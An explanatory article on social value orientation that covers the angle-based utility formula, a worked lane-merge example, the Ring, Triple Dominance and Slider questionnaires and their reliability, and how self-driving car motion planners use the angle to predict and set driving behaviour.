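# Social value orientation: measuring how much people weigh others' outcomes, and using that weight in vehicle and robot planning

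## What does the angle in social value orientation mean?

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much a person weighs another person's outcomes relative to their own. It is expressed as an angle. At 0°, a person cares only about their own outcome. As the angle rises towards 90°, they give more weight to the other person's outcome and less to their own. Below 0°, they want the other person to do worse. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) lists other names for the same idea, including social preferences, social motives, other-regarding preferences and welfare tradeoff ratios. Since 2019, engineers have also used the angle in motion-planning software for self-driving cars, both to predict what human drivers will do and to set how considerately the car drives.

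### One merge, worked through

A driver is in the slow lane of a busy highway, and another driver wants to merge ahead from the on-ramp. Opening a gap would delay the first driver by 3 seconds and save the merging driver 8, and the first driver has to decide whether to do it.

The standard way to answer is with a utility, a number that ranks the options so that the person picks the highest:

U = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

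Here φ (phi) is the weight angle. Staying put gives both people a payoff of 0. Opening the gap gives the driver −3 and the other person +8, so the driver opens it when

−3 cos φ + 8 sin φ > 0

The cosine is positive for any angle between −90° and 90°, so dividing the inequality by it gives tan φ > 3/8, or φ above about 20.6°. A driver at 25° would therefore let the car in, while one at 15° would not. If yielding instead delayed the driver by 8 seconds and saved the other car only 3, the threshold would rise to about 69.4°. Very few people would yield in that case, and if they did, the two drivers together would lose 5 seconds.

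The tangent of the angle φ is the exchange rate between the other person's time and the driver's. The driver weights their own seconds by cos φ and the other person's by sin φ, so saving the other person one second is worth sin φ / cos φ = tan φ seconds of the driver's own time. At 45°, the rate is one for one. At 10°, the driver would give up less than a fifth of a second to save the other person a whole second. As the angle approaches 90°, the rate grows without limit.

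For most people, a plain multiplier on the other person's payoff would rank the options the same way as the angle does. But a pure altruist, who puts no weight on their own payoff, would need an infinite multiplier, whereas the angle represents this case as 90 degrees. With either method, both payoffs have to be in the same unit, which is easy when they are measured in seconds but much harder when they include comfort and safety.

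### The payoff plane and the four labels

The formula can be drawn as a graph with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Each outcome is a point, and opening the gap is the point (−3, 8), up and to the left of the origin. The person's orientation is an arrow from the origin at the angle φ, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. The utility of a point is how far it lies along the direction of that arrow. The point for opening the gap is at 110.6°, and opening the gap is better than staying put for anyone whose arrow is less than 90° from it, so the threshold is again 110.6° − 90° = 20.6°.

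If all the options lie on a circle around the origin, the person prefers the one their arrow points at. (A point at angle θ on a circle of radius r has utility r cos(φ − θ), which is largest when θ equals φ.) Their choice therefore reveals the angle directly, and much of the work on measuring social value orientation relies on this.

Four directions have standard names. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, place them as follows:

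- Altruistic, near 90°: the person maximises the other's payoff and ignores their own.
- Prosocial, near 45°: the person maximises joint gain, the sum of the two payoffs.
- Individualistic (or egoistic), near 0°: the person maximises their own payoff and is indifferent to the other's.
- Competitive, near −45°: the person maximises their own payoff minus the other's.

In *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) covered all four orientations with one question. They asked 148 people to choose one of four ways to divide money with an anonymous stranger: 85 for themselves and 15 for the stranger, 100 and 50, 85 and 85, or 50 and 100. These options lie almost exactly on a circle centred on (50, 50), at angles of −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°. Most people (73.6%) chose 85 each, which is the equal split and has the largest total. Another 16.9% took 100 for themselves,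 5.4% gave the stranger 100, and 4.1% chose 85 and 15.

That last choice implies a negative angle. Someone who prefers 85 and 15 to 100 and 50 gives up 15 of their own to leave a stranger 35 worse off. Their utility counts the stranger's payoff negatively, and under the formula they would make this choice only at an angle below about −23.2°. Similarly, a driver would speed up to close a gap, losing 1 second to delay another car by 4, only at an angle below about −14.0°. A driver at 0° won't give up any time to help or hurt someone else, so selfish and competitive drivers can behave differently when blocking another car also delays the driver doing it.

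The circle continues past these labels to angles at which people would put a negative weight on their own payoff. *Social Propensities* (2017) labels one range of these angles "masochistic". Schwarting and colleagues exclude such angles and consider only what they call rational social preferences.

The labels mark points on a continuous scale. A driver at 21° would let the car in, though that angle is slightly closer to individualistic than to prosocial. "Prosocial" also has a broader meaning in psychology than in the formula. Psychologists apply it both to people who want the largest total payoff and to people with inequality aversion, who want a small difference between the two payoffs. A weighted sum of the two payoffs captures only the first motive.

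### From laboratory games to the road

In experimental games, a player's choice may not reveal the motive behind it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A player may defect out of selfishness or because they expect the other to defect. The idea grew out of this problem, which led psychologists to use "decomposed" games, in which one person chooses between pairs of payoffs for self and other, and nobody's reply affects the result. Messick and McClintock's 1968 paper on the motives behind choices in games is one of the early sources of the technique. Ackermann and colleagues still use its vocabulary when they describe their four-way question as a "quadruple dominance" item, in which each option is best for exactly one motive.

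Before 1973, the motives had been treated as a list of separate types. That year, Griesinger and Livingston replaced the list with a geometric model, in which a single parameter represents the relative weights a person puts on their own and the other player's outcomes. The earlier definitions correspond to particular values of this parameter.

Liebrand then turned the circle into a practical test. In *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour* (1984), he sorted people by the four motives before they drew on a shared resource in groups of 7 or 20. Competitive people took the most for themselves, and cooperative and altruistic people took the least. *Value Orientation and Conformity* (Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues, 1986) describes the technique. Each person made 32 choices between neighbouring points on two circles, such as $3.30 for self and $7.90 for the other,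 or $6.00 for each. The experimenters added up the amounts the person chose for self and for other, and the two totals formed a "value vector" whose direction estimates the angle.

For the next three decades the angle remained mostly a laboratory measure. The 2019 paper by Schwarting and colleagues applied it to highway driving. It kept the utility formula and the four labels, but the payoffs were no longer sums of money set by an experimenter.

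### What a motion planner does with the angle

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that works out how to steer, accelerate and brake over the next few seconds. It starts from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, searches for the best-scoring path that breaks no safety constraint, and sends the first steering and pedal commands to the car. A moment later it repeats the calculation with new measurements.

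The score comes from a reward function, which is a weighted sum of driving features such as delay, comfort, distance to other cars and progress towards the destination. In the planner's version of the utility, the car's reward replaces "own payoff" and another car's reward replaces "other's payoff".

Schwarting and colleagues estimated the weights in the reward function from recordings of real traffic on US Highway 101. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. If drivers in the recordings regularly accept a delay to avoid hard braking, the method puts a high weight on comfort. In reinforcement learning, engineers instead write the reward function themselves, and the system learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn more reward. Engineers can include the angle in that function too, so that the car's reward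 rises when other cars' rewards rise.

Prediction is harder than scoring because the other drivers are also reacting. Planners of this kind treat traffic as a best-response game, in which each driver chooses the best plan given everyone else's. The plans form a Nash equilibrium when no driver could do better by changing their own plan alone, and the planner uses that equilibrium to predict what everyone will do.

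In the merge example, suppose that pushing into a closed gap is as bad for each driver as a 50-second delay, and that the merging driver is purely selfish. The driver already in the lane does best to open the gap if the other car is going to merge regardless, and to hold position if it is going to wait. The merging driver does best to go if there is a gap and wait if there isn't. "Open and merge" and "hold and wait" are therefore both Nash equilibria, whether the lane driver's angle is 0° or 45°. The angle changes only which of the two the lane driver prefers.

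The tie breaks if one driver clearly moves first. If the lane driver commits and the other responds, the 20.6° threshold returns. Game theorists call this leader-and-follower arrangement a Stackelberg game, and Schwarting and colleagues think it suits a four-way stop, where the order of arrival determines who goes first. On the highway it is often unclear who leads, so they model all drivers as choosing at once.

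### Three angles under one name

Papers on vehicles and papers on people both write "SVO" for what are really three different numbers.

The weight angle is the φ in the utility formula, which models how a person or machine makes choices. A theorist can ascribe an angle to a person, and an engineer can set one for a car. The car's angle is a design decision, so there is nothing to measure.

The slider score comes from the Slider Measure, a questionnaire by Murphy and colleagues in which people divide money along six ranges of options. The score is the angle of their average allocation, measured from the point (50, 50). Slider scores and weight angles are both in degrees, but the same motive can have different angles on the two scales. The last column lists the scores Murphy and colleagues give for people who follow each motive with perfect consistency.

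| Label | Ideal weight angle | Utility of opening the gap (−3, +8) | Slider score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 8.0 | 61.39° |
| Prosocial (joint gain) | 45° | 3.5 | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | 0° | −3.0 | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | −45° | −7.8 | −16.26° |

The scores bunch together because the six ranges cover only part of the circle, as Murphy and colleagues note. This does no harm when the purpose is to compare people with one another, but it matters a good deal if somebody uses a score as φ in the utility formula. A perfect competitor would give up one unit to make the other person lose one. With their score of −16.26° as φ, the formula predicts that they would give up only about 0.29 units.

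A second mismatch is that even a perfectly accurate slider score cannot always be used to predict whether a driver will let the merging car in. The six ranges are the lines that join the four payoff points in the experiment of Ackermann and colleagues. Someone who follows the utility formula exactly will choose one end of each line, and everyone with a weight angle above 0° and below about 22.4° will choose the same six ends. They all score 7.82°, which was also the most common score in the sample of Murphy and colleagues. Yet a driver at 5° keeps the merging car out, while a driver at 21° lets it in. Real people often stop partway along a line, so actual scores vary more than this.

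The inferred angle is a planner's estimate of another driver's weight angle, based on how the car moves. The planner predicts a path for each of many candidate angles and favours the angle whose path is closest to what the driver did. This estimate can change within seconds, which nobody would expect of a questionnaire score. In one recorded merge that Schwarting and colleagues analyse, the driver being asked to make room looks egoistic at first, more prosocial while dropping back, and egoistic again after the other car has merged.

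An inferred angle also depends on the reward function used to infer it. Suppose a driver loses 3 seconds by opening a gap that saves another driver 8 seconds. If the reward function counts only time, the driver's inferred angle is at least 20.6°. If it also counts the discomfort of braking as equivalent to 2 more lost seconds, the driver's loss rises to 5 seconds, and the same motion implies an angle of at least 32.0°.

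## How is a person's orientation measured?

Psychologists measure orientation with a questionnaire that states the payoffs, so they don't have to estimate how much a person minds braking or waiting. Each question offers several ways to divide money or points between the respondent and a stranger, and the respondent picks one. Most studies use the Ring Measure or the Slider Measure, which give an angle, or the Triple Dominance Measure, which gives only a category.

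### The Ring Measure

The Ring Measure is Liebrand's circle test. The usual version has 24 points spaced 15° apart around a circle, and each of its 24 questions is a choice between two neighbouring points. *Social preferences correlate with cortical thickness of the orbito-frontal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, used real money and a circle with a radius of €15, centred at €15 for each person. In one question, the respondent couldeither take €28 and give the other person €22.50, or take €29.50 and give the other person €18.90. The first option costs the respondent €1.50 and gives the other person €3.60 more. Under the utility formula, people choose it if their weight angle is above about 22.5°, halfway between the two points (30° and 15°).

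Each of the 24 choices can be drawn as an arrow from the centre. The score is again the direction of their sum, and the length of the sum shows how consistent the answers were. A perfectly selfish respondent, for example, chooses the point at 0° both times it appears, never chooses the point at 180°, and chooses every other point once. One arrow to each of the 24 points would cancel out, so replacing the 180° arrow with a second 0° arrow leaves a sum that points at 0° and is two radii long, or €30 on this circle. Someone who flipped a coin for every question would typically get a sum about a third as long, so a short sum suggests careless or confused answers.

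A perfectly consistent respondent can only score a multiple of 15°. For example, people with weight angles of 10° and 20° answer all 24 questions identically, and both score 15°. Scores between these multiples come from ties or from answers that don't all fit a single angle.

The circle is usually centred on zero, so many of the options involve losses. A sample question in *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a summary of the instrument, offers either $14.50 for the respondent and −$3.90 for the other person, or $13.00 and −$7.00. *Individual Choices in Dynamic Networks*, an experiment on how people form and drop relationships, moved the centre to 10 points for each person, partly because people find it easier to compare gains. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the choices of someone who follows the utility formula, but it could affect someone who minds losing money more than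 they enjoy gaining it.

*How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* gives another reason for keeping the options on a circle. Most published models of how people value such payoffs then predict the same choices, so researchers can estimate an angle without first deciding which model is right. However, the answers give them little evidence for choosing between the models.

### The Triple Dominance Measure

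Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, used a shorter questionnaire with nine questions. Each question has a competitive, an individualistic and a prosocial option. In the first question, the competitive option gives the respondent 480 points and the other person 80, which is the largest gap of the three at 400 points. The individualistic option gives the respondent 540, the most they can get, and the other person 280. The prosocial option gives each person 480, which is the largest total and leaves no gap.

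The printed form, *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, tells respondents to imagine a stranger they will never knowingly meet, who is also making choices. The points are imaginary, but respondents should treat them as valuable. These are the nine questions, with the respondent's points first:

| Question | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480, 480 | 540, 280 | 480, 80 |
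| 2 | 500, 500 | 560, 300 | 500, 100 |
| 3 | 520, 520 | 580, 320 | 520, 120 |
| 4 | 490, 490 | 560, 300 | 500, 100 |
| 5 | 500, 500 | 560, 300 | 490, 90 |
| 6 | 500, 500 | 570, 300 | 500, 100 |
| 7 | 510, 510 | 560, 300 | 510, 110 |
| 8 | 500, 500 | 550, 300 | 500, 100 |
| 9 | 490, 490 | 540, 300 | 480, 100 |

A respondent who makes at least six choices of one kind gets that label, and everyone else is unclassified. The order of the options varies between questions, so someone who circles A for every question makes three choices of each kind and gets no label. Someone who answers at random has about a 13% chance of getting a label.

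The rule also excludes some people who answered carefully. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, which compares Triple Dominance with the slider, gives the example of a respondent who makes five prosocial and four individualistic choices because they want some of each. In the first study by Van Lange and colleagues, 115 of 573 people were unclassified. In the comparison, 1,349 of 8,021 people across 31 countries and regions were unclassified.

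For a respondent who follows the utility formula, the label changes at weight angles of about 16.7° and −16.7°. In the first question, a respondent who chooses the prosocial option over the individualistic one gives up 60 points and the other person gets 200 more, and 60/200 is the tangent of 16.7°. The other eight questions use similar amounts, so they mostly repeat the same test. Drivers with weight angles of 20° and 60° would both be labelled prosocial, so an engineer who needs a value for φ can't get one from this questionnaire.

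Some researchers count choices instead of assigning labels. *The Interrelations Between Social Class, Personal Relative Deprivation, and Prosociality* scores each respondent by how many equal splits they chose out of nine. This keeps everyone in the sample, but a respondent who scores zero could be either individualistic or competitive.

### The Slider Measure

Murphy and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that most people would answer consistently and that would give a finer score than a category. Each of their six primary items is a line joining the payoff points for two of the four orientations, so each respondent compares every pair of points exactly once.

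In the paper version, each line shows nine options. The respondent marks one and writes the two amounts next to it, so the researcher can check that the respondent understood the task. In the online version, the respondent drags a slider and watches the amounts change. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the respondent's payoff first, and the last column shows an invented respondent's answers.

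| Item | Ends of the line | Orientations at the ends | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) to (85, 15) | Prosocial, competitive | (85, 85) |
| 2 | (85, 15) to (100, 50) | Competitive, individualistic | (100, 50) |
| 3 | (50, 100) to (85, 85) | Altruistic, prosocial | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) to (85, 15) | Altruistic, competitive | (85, 15) |
| 5 | (100, 50) to (50, 100) | Individualistic, altruistic | (75, 75) |
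| 6 | (100, 50) to (85, 85) | Individualistic, prosocial | (93, 68) |

(Nine optional secondary items separate prosocial people who want the largest total from those who want equality.)

The scoring rule for the six primary items is

score = arctan [(mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)]

The example respondent took 523 in total and gave the other person 378, so the means are 87.17 and 63. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 37.17 and 13, and the arctangent of 13/37.17 is about 19.3°.

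Subtracting 50 means that the angle is measured from the centre of the circle. Without the subtraction, this respondent would score 35.9°. A researcher who changes the size of the payoffs has to change the 50 as well. *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure* (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019), a manual for software that runs the questionnaire, includes this adjustment in the formula. If all the amounts are halved, for example, the software subtracts 25.

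A score of 19.3° counts as individualistic, even though this person gave up 25 to split item 5 equally and another 7 on item 6 to give the other person 18 more. A perfectly selfish respondent would have kept 100 on both items.

The score is low mainly because of item 4, where the respondent kept 85 and left the other person 15. If they had kept 50 and given the other person 100, they would have scored 40.9°, well inside the prosocial range. Item 4 has the widest range of payoffs for the other person, and people's choices also differ most on it. de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the six items to members of the Dutch public once a month for six months. The standard deviation of the amount given to the other person was between 23 and 25 on item 4, and never above 14.5 on any other item.

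Crosetto and colleagues' software also reports the tangent of the score as the weight the respondent puts on the other person's payoff. This weight is 0.35 for the example respondent, but someone with a fixed weight of 0.35 would have kept 100 on both item 5 and item 6.

### Why a perfect altruist scores 61.39°

A perfect altruist always chooses whatever gives the other person the most. On items 3, 4 and 5, they choose (50, 100). The other three lines don't include this point, so the altruist's best choice is (85, 85) on items 1 and 6 and (100, 50) on item 2. They average 70 for themselves, although they don't care about their own payoff. The other person averages 86.67, so the altruist's score is the arctangent of 36.67/20, or 61.39°. To score 90°, the altruist would need to average 50 for themselves, which is impossible on these six lines.

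The choice of lines also explains why joint gain and individualism each have a range of ideal scores. On item 5 the two payoffs always add up to 150, so someone who cares only about joint gain could choose any point. Item 1 always gives the respondent 85, so a perfect individualist could choose any point there too.

Murphy and colleagues put each category boundary halfway between the nearest scores of two neighbouring types:

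- Altruistic and prosocial: (61.39° + 52.91°) / 2 = 57.15°
- Prosocial and individualistic: (37.09° + 7.82°) / 2 = 22.45°
- Individualistic and competitive: (−7.82° − 16.26°) / 2 = −12.04°

These boundaries depend on which lines the items use. But the 22.45° boundary falls between the two most common kinds of respondent, whose scores in the Dutch sample clustered near 8° and 35°.

The competitive category is much harder to get into. The lowest possible score is −16.26°, so the category is only about 4° wide. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* points out that a competitive person has a reason to answer differently from an individualist only on items 1 and 2. An otherwise perfect competitor who answered item 2 as an individualist by mistake would score −7.82° and not be classified as competitive. Of the 8,021 people in that comparison, the slider classified 213 as competitive and Triple Dominance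 classified 913. The slider probably misses some competitive people, though Triple Dominance may also encourage competitive choices by offering one in every question.

### Checking for careless answers

Because the slider items pair each of the four points with every other, researchers can check whether a respondent's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The example respondent preferred (100, 50) to (85, 15) on item 2, and (85, 15) to (50, 100) on item 4. On item 5 they should therefore have chosen a position closer to (100, 50) than to (50, 100), but they chose the midpoint.

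These answers contradict each other if stopping halfway means having no preference between the two ends. But a respondent who likes equality has a good reason to stop at (75, 75), because neither end of the line gives both people the same amount. Whether this respondent passes the check depends on how the researcher treats midpoints.

Murphy and colleagues gave the slider and the ring to 56 university students. On the slider, 98% gave fully transitive answers, while only 55% were consistent on the ring. The researchers concluded that almost everyone has well-defined preferences and that the ring is not very good at measuring them.

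The comparison is somewhat biased against the ring measure, because people answer 24 questions, often between nearly identical options, and can make a mistake on any of them. The slider measure has only six questions, and its transitivity check is fairly easy to pass. Someone who picked one end of each line at random would pass 37.5% of the time, because 24 of the 64 possible patterns are transitive.

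Intransitive answers were also more common in larger samples than among the 56 students. In the Dutch survey, 9% of the sets of answers were intransitive, and 10% of the people in the 31-country dataset gave intransitive answers. The main analysis in the comparison of the slider with Triple Dominance included those people. According to that paper, most studies using the slider don't exclude anyone for intransitive answers.

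A transitivity check can also miss people who don't engage with the questions. Someone who marks the exact middle of every line passes the check because they never express a preference to contradict. They score 22.6° and are classed as prosocial, less than a fifth of a degree above the cutoff. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) found in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* that the slider spreads random answers unevenly across the categories. Careless respondents are therefore more likely to get some labels than others, which can distort a study's count of each type.

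The length of the arrow from (50, 50) to the respondent's average allocation helps with this. For the person who marks every midpoint, the length is 32.5. de Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded anyone whose arrow was shorter than 35, a cutoff two standard deviations below the mean length of about 40. The example respondent's arrow is 39.4 long, so they would stay in the sample. In the Dutch data, 7% of the sets of answers gave arrows that were too short, and the two checks together removed 302 of 2,176.

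A stricter cutoff removes many more people. Raising it to 40 would have excluded 36.4% of the Dutch answers, as well as the example respondent. It would also come close to excluding people for their motives, because someone who chose the most equal split on every item would have an arrow only about 40.5 long, compared with almost 43 for someone who maximised joint gain.

### Real money or imaginary points

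Triple Dominance uses imaginary points, so respondents give up nothing by being generous. Murphy and colleagues used a lottery to attach real money to the choices. In each session they drew four people and carried out one decision from each, at half a Swiss franc per unit. The people they paid received 81.70 francs on average, or about $77.

When the choices involve real money, the researcher also has to decide who pays whom. Crosetto and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, A gives to B, B gives to C, and so on until the last person gives to A. Everyone both gives and receives, so some people may be generous because they expect someone else to be generous to them. In the other, people are paired, and the software randomly picks whose choice counts in each pair. This leaves less room for such expectations, but people may take their choice less seriously because they know it has only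 a 50% chance of counting.

The Dutch survey used imaginary amounts because most earlier studies had done so. Researchers don't generally expect real money to change the scores much, but de Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a study of Argentine students whose scores were much less stable when the money was real.

### Scores and labels

Many researchers convert slider scores into labels, often just "prosocial" and "proself" (individualistic or competitive). Murphy and colleagues advise against this because labels discard information and make real effects harder to detect. In the Dutch data, the two-way split accounted for 77% of the variation in scores, and all four labels for 81%.

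The labels mostly hide differences between people within a category. Respondents at 23° and 57° are both labeled prosocial, while one at 22° is labeled individualistic. People near the 22.45° boundary are also the most likely to change labels when they retake the questionnaire. If the example respondent had chosen (85, 85) on item 6, giving up another 8 units, they would have scored 23.8° and been labeled prosocial.

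## How stable is the score, and what behaviour does it predict?

A slider score can help predict what someone will do next month only if they would get a similar score then. To check this, psychologists give the same people the questionnaire twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation is the questionnaire's test–retest reliability. A value of 1 means that the first scores predict the second perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help at all.

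When Murphy and colleagues introduced the slider, they tested its stability in three sessions a week apart, with two questionnaires in each. Among the 46 people who took the slider twice, the scores correlated at 0.915, and 41 people stayed in the same category. Scores on the ring correlated at only 0.599 among 44 people, although its two sessions were two weeks apart, which puts it at a slight disadvantage. With Triple Dominance, 32 of 46 people stayed in the same category.

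Later studies used larger samples or longer gaps. de Matos Fernandes and colleagues began with 495 people from a representative Dutch panel. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, followed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They started with 1,009 people in November 2015 and ran the sixth and last wave in December 2019. Höglinger and Wehrli had already analysed the first two waves of that panel. Reyna, Belaus and colleagues (2018), in *Social Values Orientation Measure Scale*, tested university students in Córdoba, Argentina. The table also includes a one-hour retest by Ackermann and Murphy and a three-month retest by Bakker and Dijkstra.

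| Time between tests | People | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an hour | 124 | 0.72 | Ackermann and Murphy |
| One week | 46 | 0.915 | Murphy and colleagues |
| One week | 872 | 0.79 | Höglinger and Wehrli |
| One week | 155, unpaid | 0.75 | Reyna and colleagues |
| One week | 62, paid | 0.35 | Reyna and colleagues |
| Three months | 86 or 89 | 0.60 or 0.698 | Bakker and Dijkstra |
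| Five months | 495 at the start | 0.66 | de Matos Fernandes and colleagues |
| Two years | 451 | 0.64 | Frei and colleagues |
| Four years | 397 | 0.58 | Frei and colleagues |

(The last two figures are rank correlations, which compare the order people come in and ignore the distances between their scores.)

The 0.915 looks high by chance. With 46 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.95, and every other figure in the table is below that range. Few people change how much they care about strangers in an hour, so most of the gap between the one-hour result of 0.72 and 1 is probably noise in how people answer.

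Noise also accounts for much of the apparent change over four years. In the American panel, the correlation between scores fell to 0.79 after one week and 0.58 after four years, so half of the total drop appeared in the first week. If that first drop is all noise, people's underlying orientations correlate at about 0.58/0.79, or 0.73, over four years. This estimate is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation, but it suggests that people's orientations are more stable than their scores.

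Frei and colleagues compare the slider with standard personality questionnaires. Over four years, the full Big Five inventory, which measures five broad traits such as agreeableness and extraversion, has reliabilities between 0.64 and 0.74. A questionnaire on the "dark factor" of personality reaches 0.81. The slider is less reliable than both questionnaires, but more reliable than a single choice in an experimental game.

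### How much one person's score moves

The main intraclass correlation in the Dutch study was 0.78, meaning that 78% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people and the other 22% comes from the same person answering differently in different months. This estimate covers only the 230 people who completed all six waves, and it leaves out inconsistent answers. When de Matos Fernandes and colleagues applied their strictest consistency rule, the correlation rose to 0.90, but only 103 people remained.

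Scores moved by an average of 5.0 degrees between the first two months and by 3.4 to 4.3 degrees between later ones. The paper gives an overall average of 3.36 degrees, which is lower than all five monthly averages. That average seems to include each person's first score as a change of zero, because the paper reports 1,380 changes, and measuring 230 people six times would produce only 1,150.

Without those zeros, about 45% of the changes were smaller than 1°, and about 8% were larger than 13.6°. Many people gave almost the same answers every month while a few changed a lot, so the average change of 4° doesn't describe either group well. On average, 12% of people changed category from one month to the next.

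Scores also became more stable as the study went on. The correlation between consecutive months rose from 0.75 to 0.84, possibly because people got used to the questions or remembered their earlier answers.

### Two results that don't fit

The Argentine result of 0.35 is too low to be explained by a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.55, well below the 0.75 for unpaid students in the same study. The obvious explanation is that people behave less predictably when generosity costs them real money.

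However, two of the more stable results also come from paid studies. Murphy and colleagues used a lottery, and Frei and colleagues paid everyone for one randomly chosen decision, at 50 cents per 100 points. So real money alone doesn't make scores unstable. Something else about the paid sessions in Córdoba may have mattered, such as how well the students understood the payments.

Later papers give different figures for the three-month result. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original study, give 0.60 for 86 students, while Frei and colleagues give 0.698 for 89 respondents. The different sample sizes suggest that the figures differ because the two teams excluded different respondents, though neither explains the discrepancy. Both papers report that about 78% of people stayed in the same category. The equivalent figures were 71% for the ring and 67% for Triple Dominance,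 so the slider's advantage was much smaller than in the original one-week comparison.

### Whether people care, and how much

Frei and colleagues also measured how stable each slider item was. Item 4, which runs from the altruistic point to the competitive one, was the most stable, with a rank correlation of 0.57 over two years and 0.55 over four. Item 3, between altruistic and prosocial (0.38 and 0.24), and item 2, between competitive and individualistic (0.26 and 0.31), were the least stable. The researchers concluded that whether people consider the other person at all is a stable tendency, while how much they do so depends more on the situation.

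At least part of this pattern has a more mundane explanation. On item 2, everyone except a competitor prefers 100 for themselves and 50 for the other person. On item 3, everyone except an altruist prefers 85 each. Competitors and altruists are rare, so most answers cluster at one end of the line, and small slips are enough to change the ranking. In the Dutch data, the standard deviation was about 28% of the line's length on item 4, but less than 20% on item 3 and less than 15% on item 2.

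Item 3 was also the only item that didn't become less stable as the gap between tests got longer. This fits noise that is the same size in every test better than a slow drift in people's generosity, which should make their answers differ more after four years than after one week.

Under either explanation, a researcher can rely on the slider more to tell whether someone cares about a stranger's payoff than to measure exactly how much.

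### How many people are competitive?

The average slider score was 28.4° in the Dutch panel and 23.9° in the American one. Both averages fall in the gap between the individualistic and prosocial clusters, so a model that gave everyone the average score would resemble relatively few people. The average fell by about 0.6° a year during the American study, and women scored about 2.6° higher than men.

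Hardly anyone scores at the extremes. In each Dutch wave, the slider identified at most one competitive person and four altruistic ones. But the number of competitive people depends heavily on the questionnaire, as the 31-country comparison in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* shows. The participants were mainly students. This table covers the 6,672 people who got a label from both questionnaires:

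| Slider label | Triple Dominance: prosocial | Triple Dominance: individualistic | Triple Dominance: competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| Individualistic | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| Competitive | 13 | 13 | 166 |

The two questionnaires gave the same label to 69.6% of these people. Chance would produce 44% agreement, given how common each label is. People don't always get the same label twice from the same questionnaire, so the researchers put the highest realistic agreement between the two at about 80%.

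Most of the disagreements are between prosocial and individualistic, and they split almost evenly by direction, with 606 people moving one way and 647 the other. Triple Dominance labelled far more people competitive than the slider did (913 compared with 192). Both measures gave that label to 166 people, who make up 18% of the Triple Dominance group and 86% of the slider group.

This is mostly because the slider has few competitive options. On item 1, which has a competitive option, people whom Triple Dominance labelled competitive averaged −0.9°, compared with 29.8° for individualists. On item 5, where both types should prefer the same option, the averages were 13.2° and 13.8°.

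The lack of competitive options can't explain the 215 people who were competitive on Triple Dominance and prosocial on the slider, because item 1 of the slider gave them a chance to be competitive and most of them can't have taken it. The researchers suggest that choosing among three separate options may bring out competitive choices that a sliding scale suppresses, or that the scale may hide people who really are competitive.

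At least some of the extra competitors seem to differ from individualists. Participants also chose one object from a small set, such as one orange cap and three blue ones, knowing that someone else would choose next. Taking a blue cap leaves the next person a choice of colours. Triple Dominance competitors left that choice 51% of the time, compared with 59% for individualists and 68% for prosocial people. The competitors also expected fewer strangers to return a lost wallet.

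The true share of competitive people is probably between the slider's 2.7% and Triple Dominance's 13.7%. It also varies widely between countries. On Triple Dominance, 3.3% of classified participants in Sweden were competitive, compared with 31.0% in South Africa. A simulated population of drivers would include about five times as many competitive people if it used the overall Triple Dominance figure instead of the slider's, and either figure may be wrong for drivers because the participants were students.

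### From a score to a choice

Murphy and colleagues tested whether the slider predicts behaviour by giving it to another 100 people, who then played a Prisoner's Dilemma once with an anonymous partner. The choices again involved real money through a lottery. People with higher scores were more likely to cooperate, with a correlation of 0.239.

The square of the correlation is 0.057, so the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in choices. If half of all players cooperate, a correlation of this size means that about 60% of the higher-scoring half cooperate, compared with 40% of the lower-scoring half. Guessing each player's choice from the score would then be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With only 100 players, the correlation is also quite uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.42.

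A modest link is what other research would suggest. Murphy and colleagues describe their result as similar in size to earlier findings from paid games, citing a 2009 meta-analysis by Balliet, Parks and Joireman. (A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies.)

In a small meta-analysis in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, prosocial people cooperated more than competitors by 0.88 standard deviations, and individualists cooperated more than competitors by 0.34. The 0.88 difference means that a randomly chosen prosocial person would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen competitor only about 73% of the time. That comparison also leaves out the individualists in the middle, who are much more common than competitors. The prosocial–competitive gap varied considerably from study to study.

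Outside these games, the link is about as weak or weaker. In the 31-country data, slider categories explained 5% of the variation in how often people left the next person a choice, and less than 2% of the variation in each measure of trust. The exact score predicted all of these better than the categories did, which is another reason to avoid the categories. Höglinger and Wehrli found only a weak correlation between slider scores and how much people reported helping others in everyday life. In Argentina, Reyna and colleagues found that how well the score predicted choices varied with the game and with how they administered the questionnaire.

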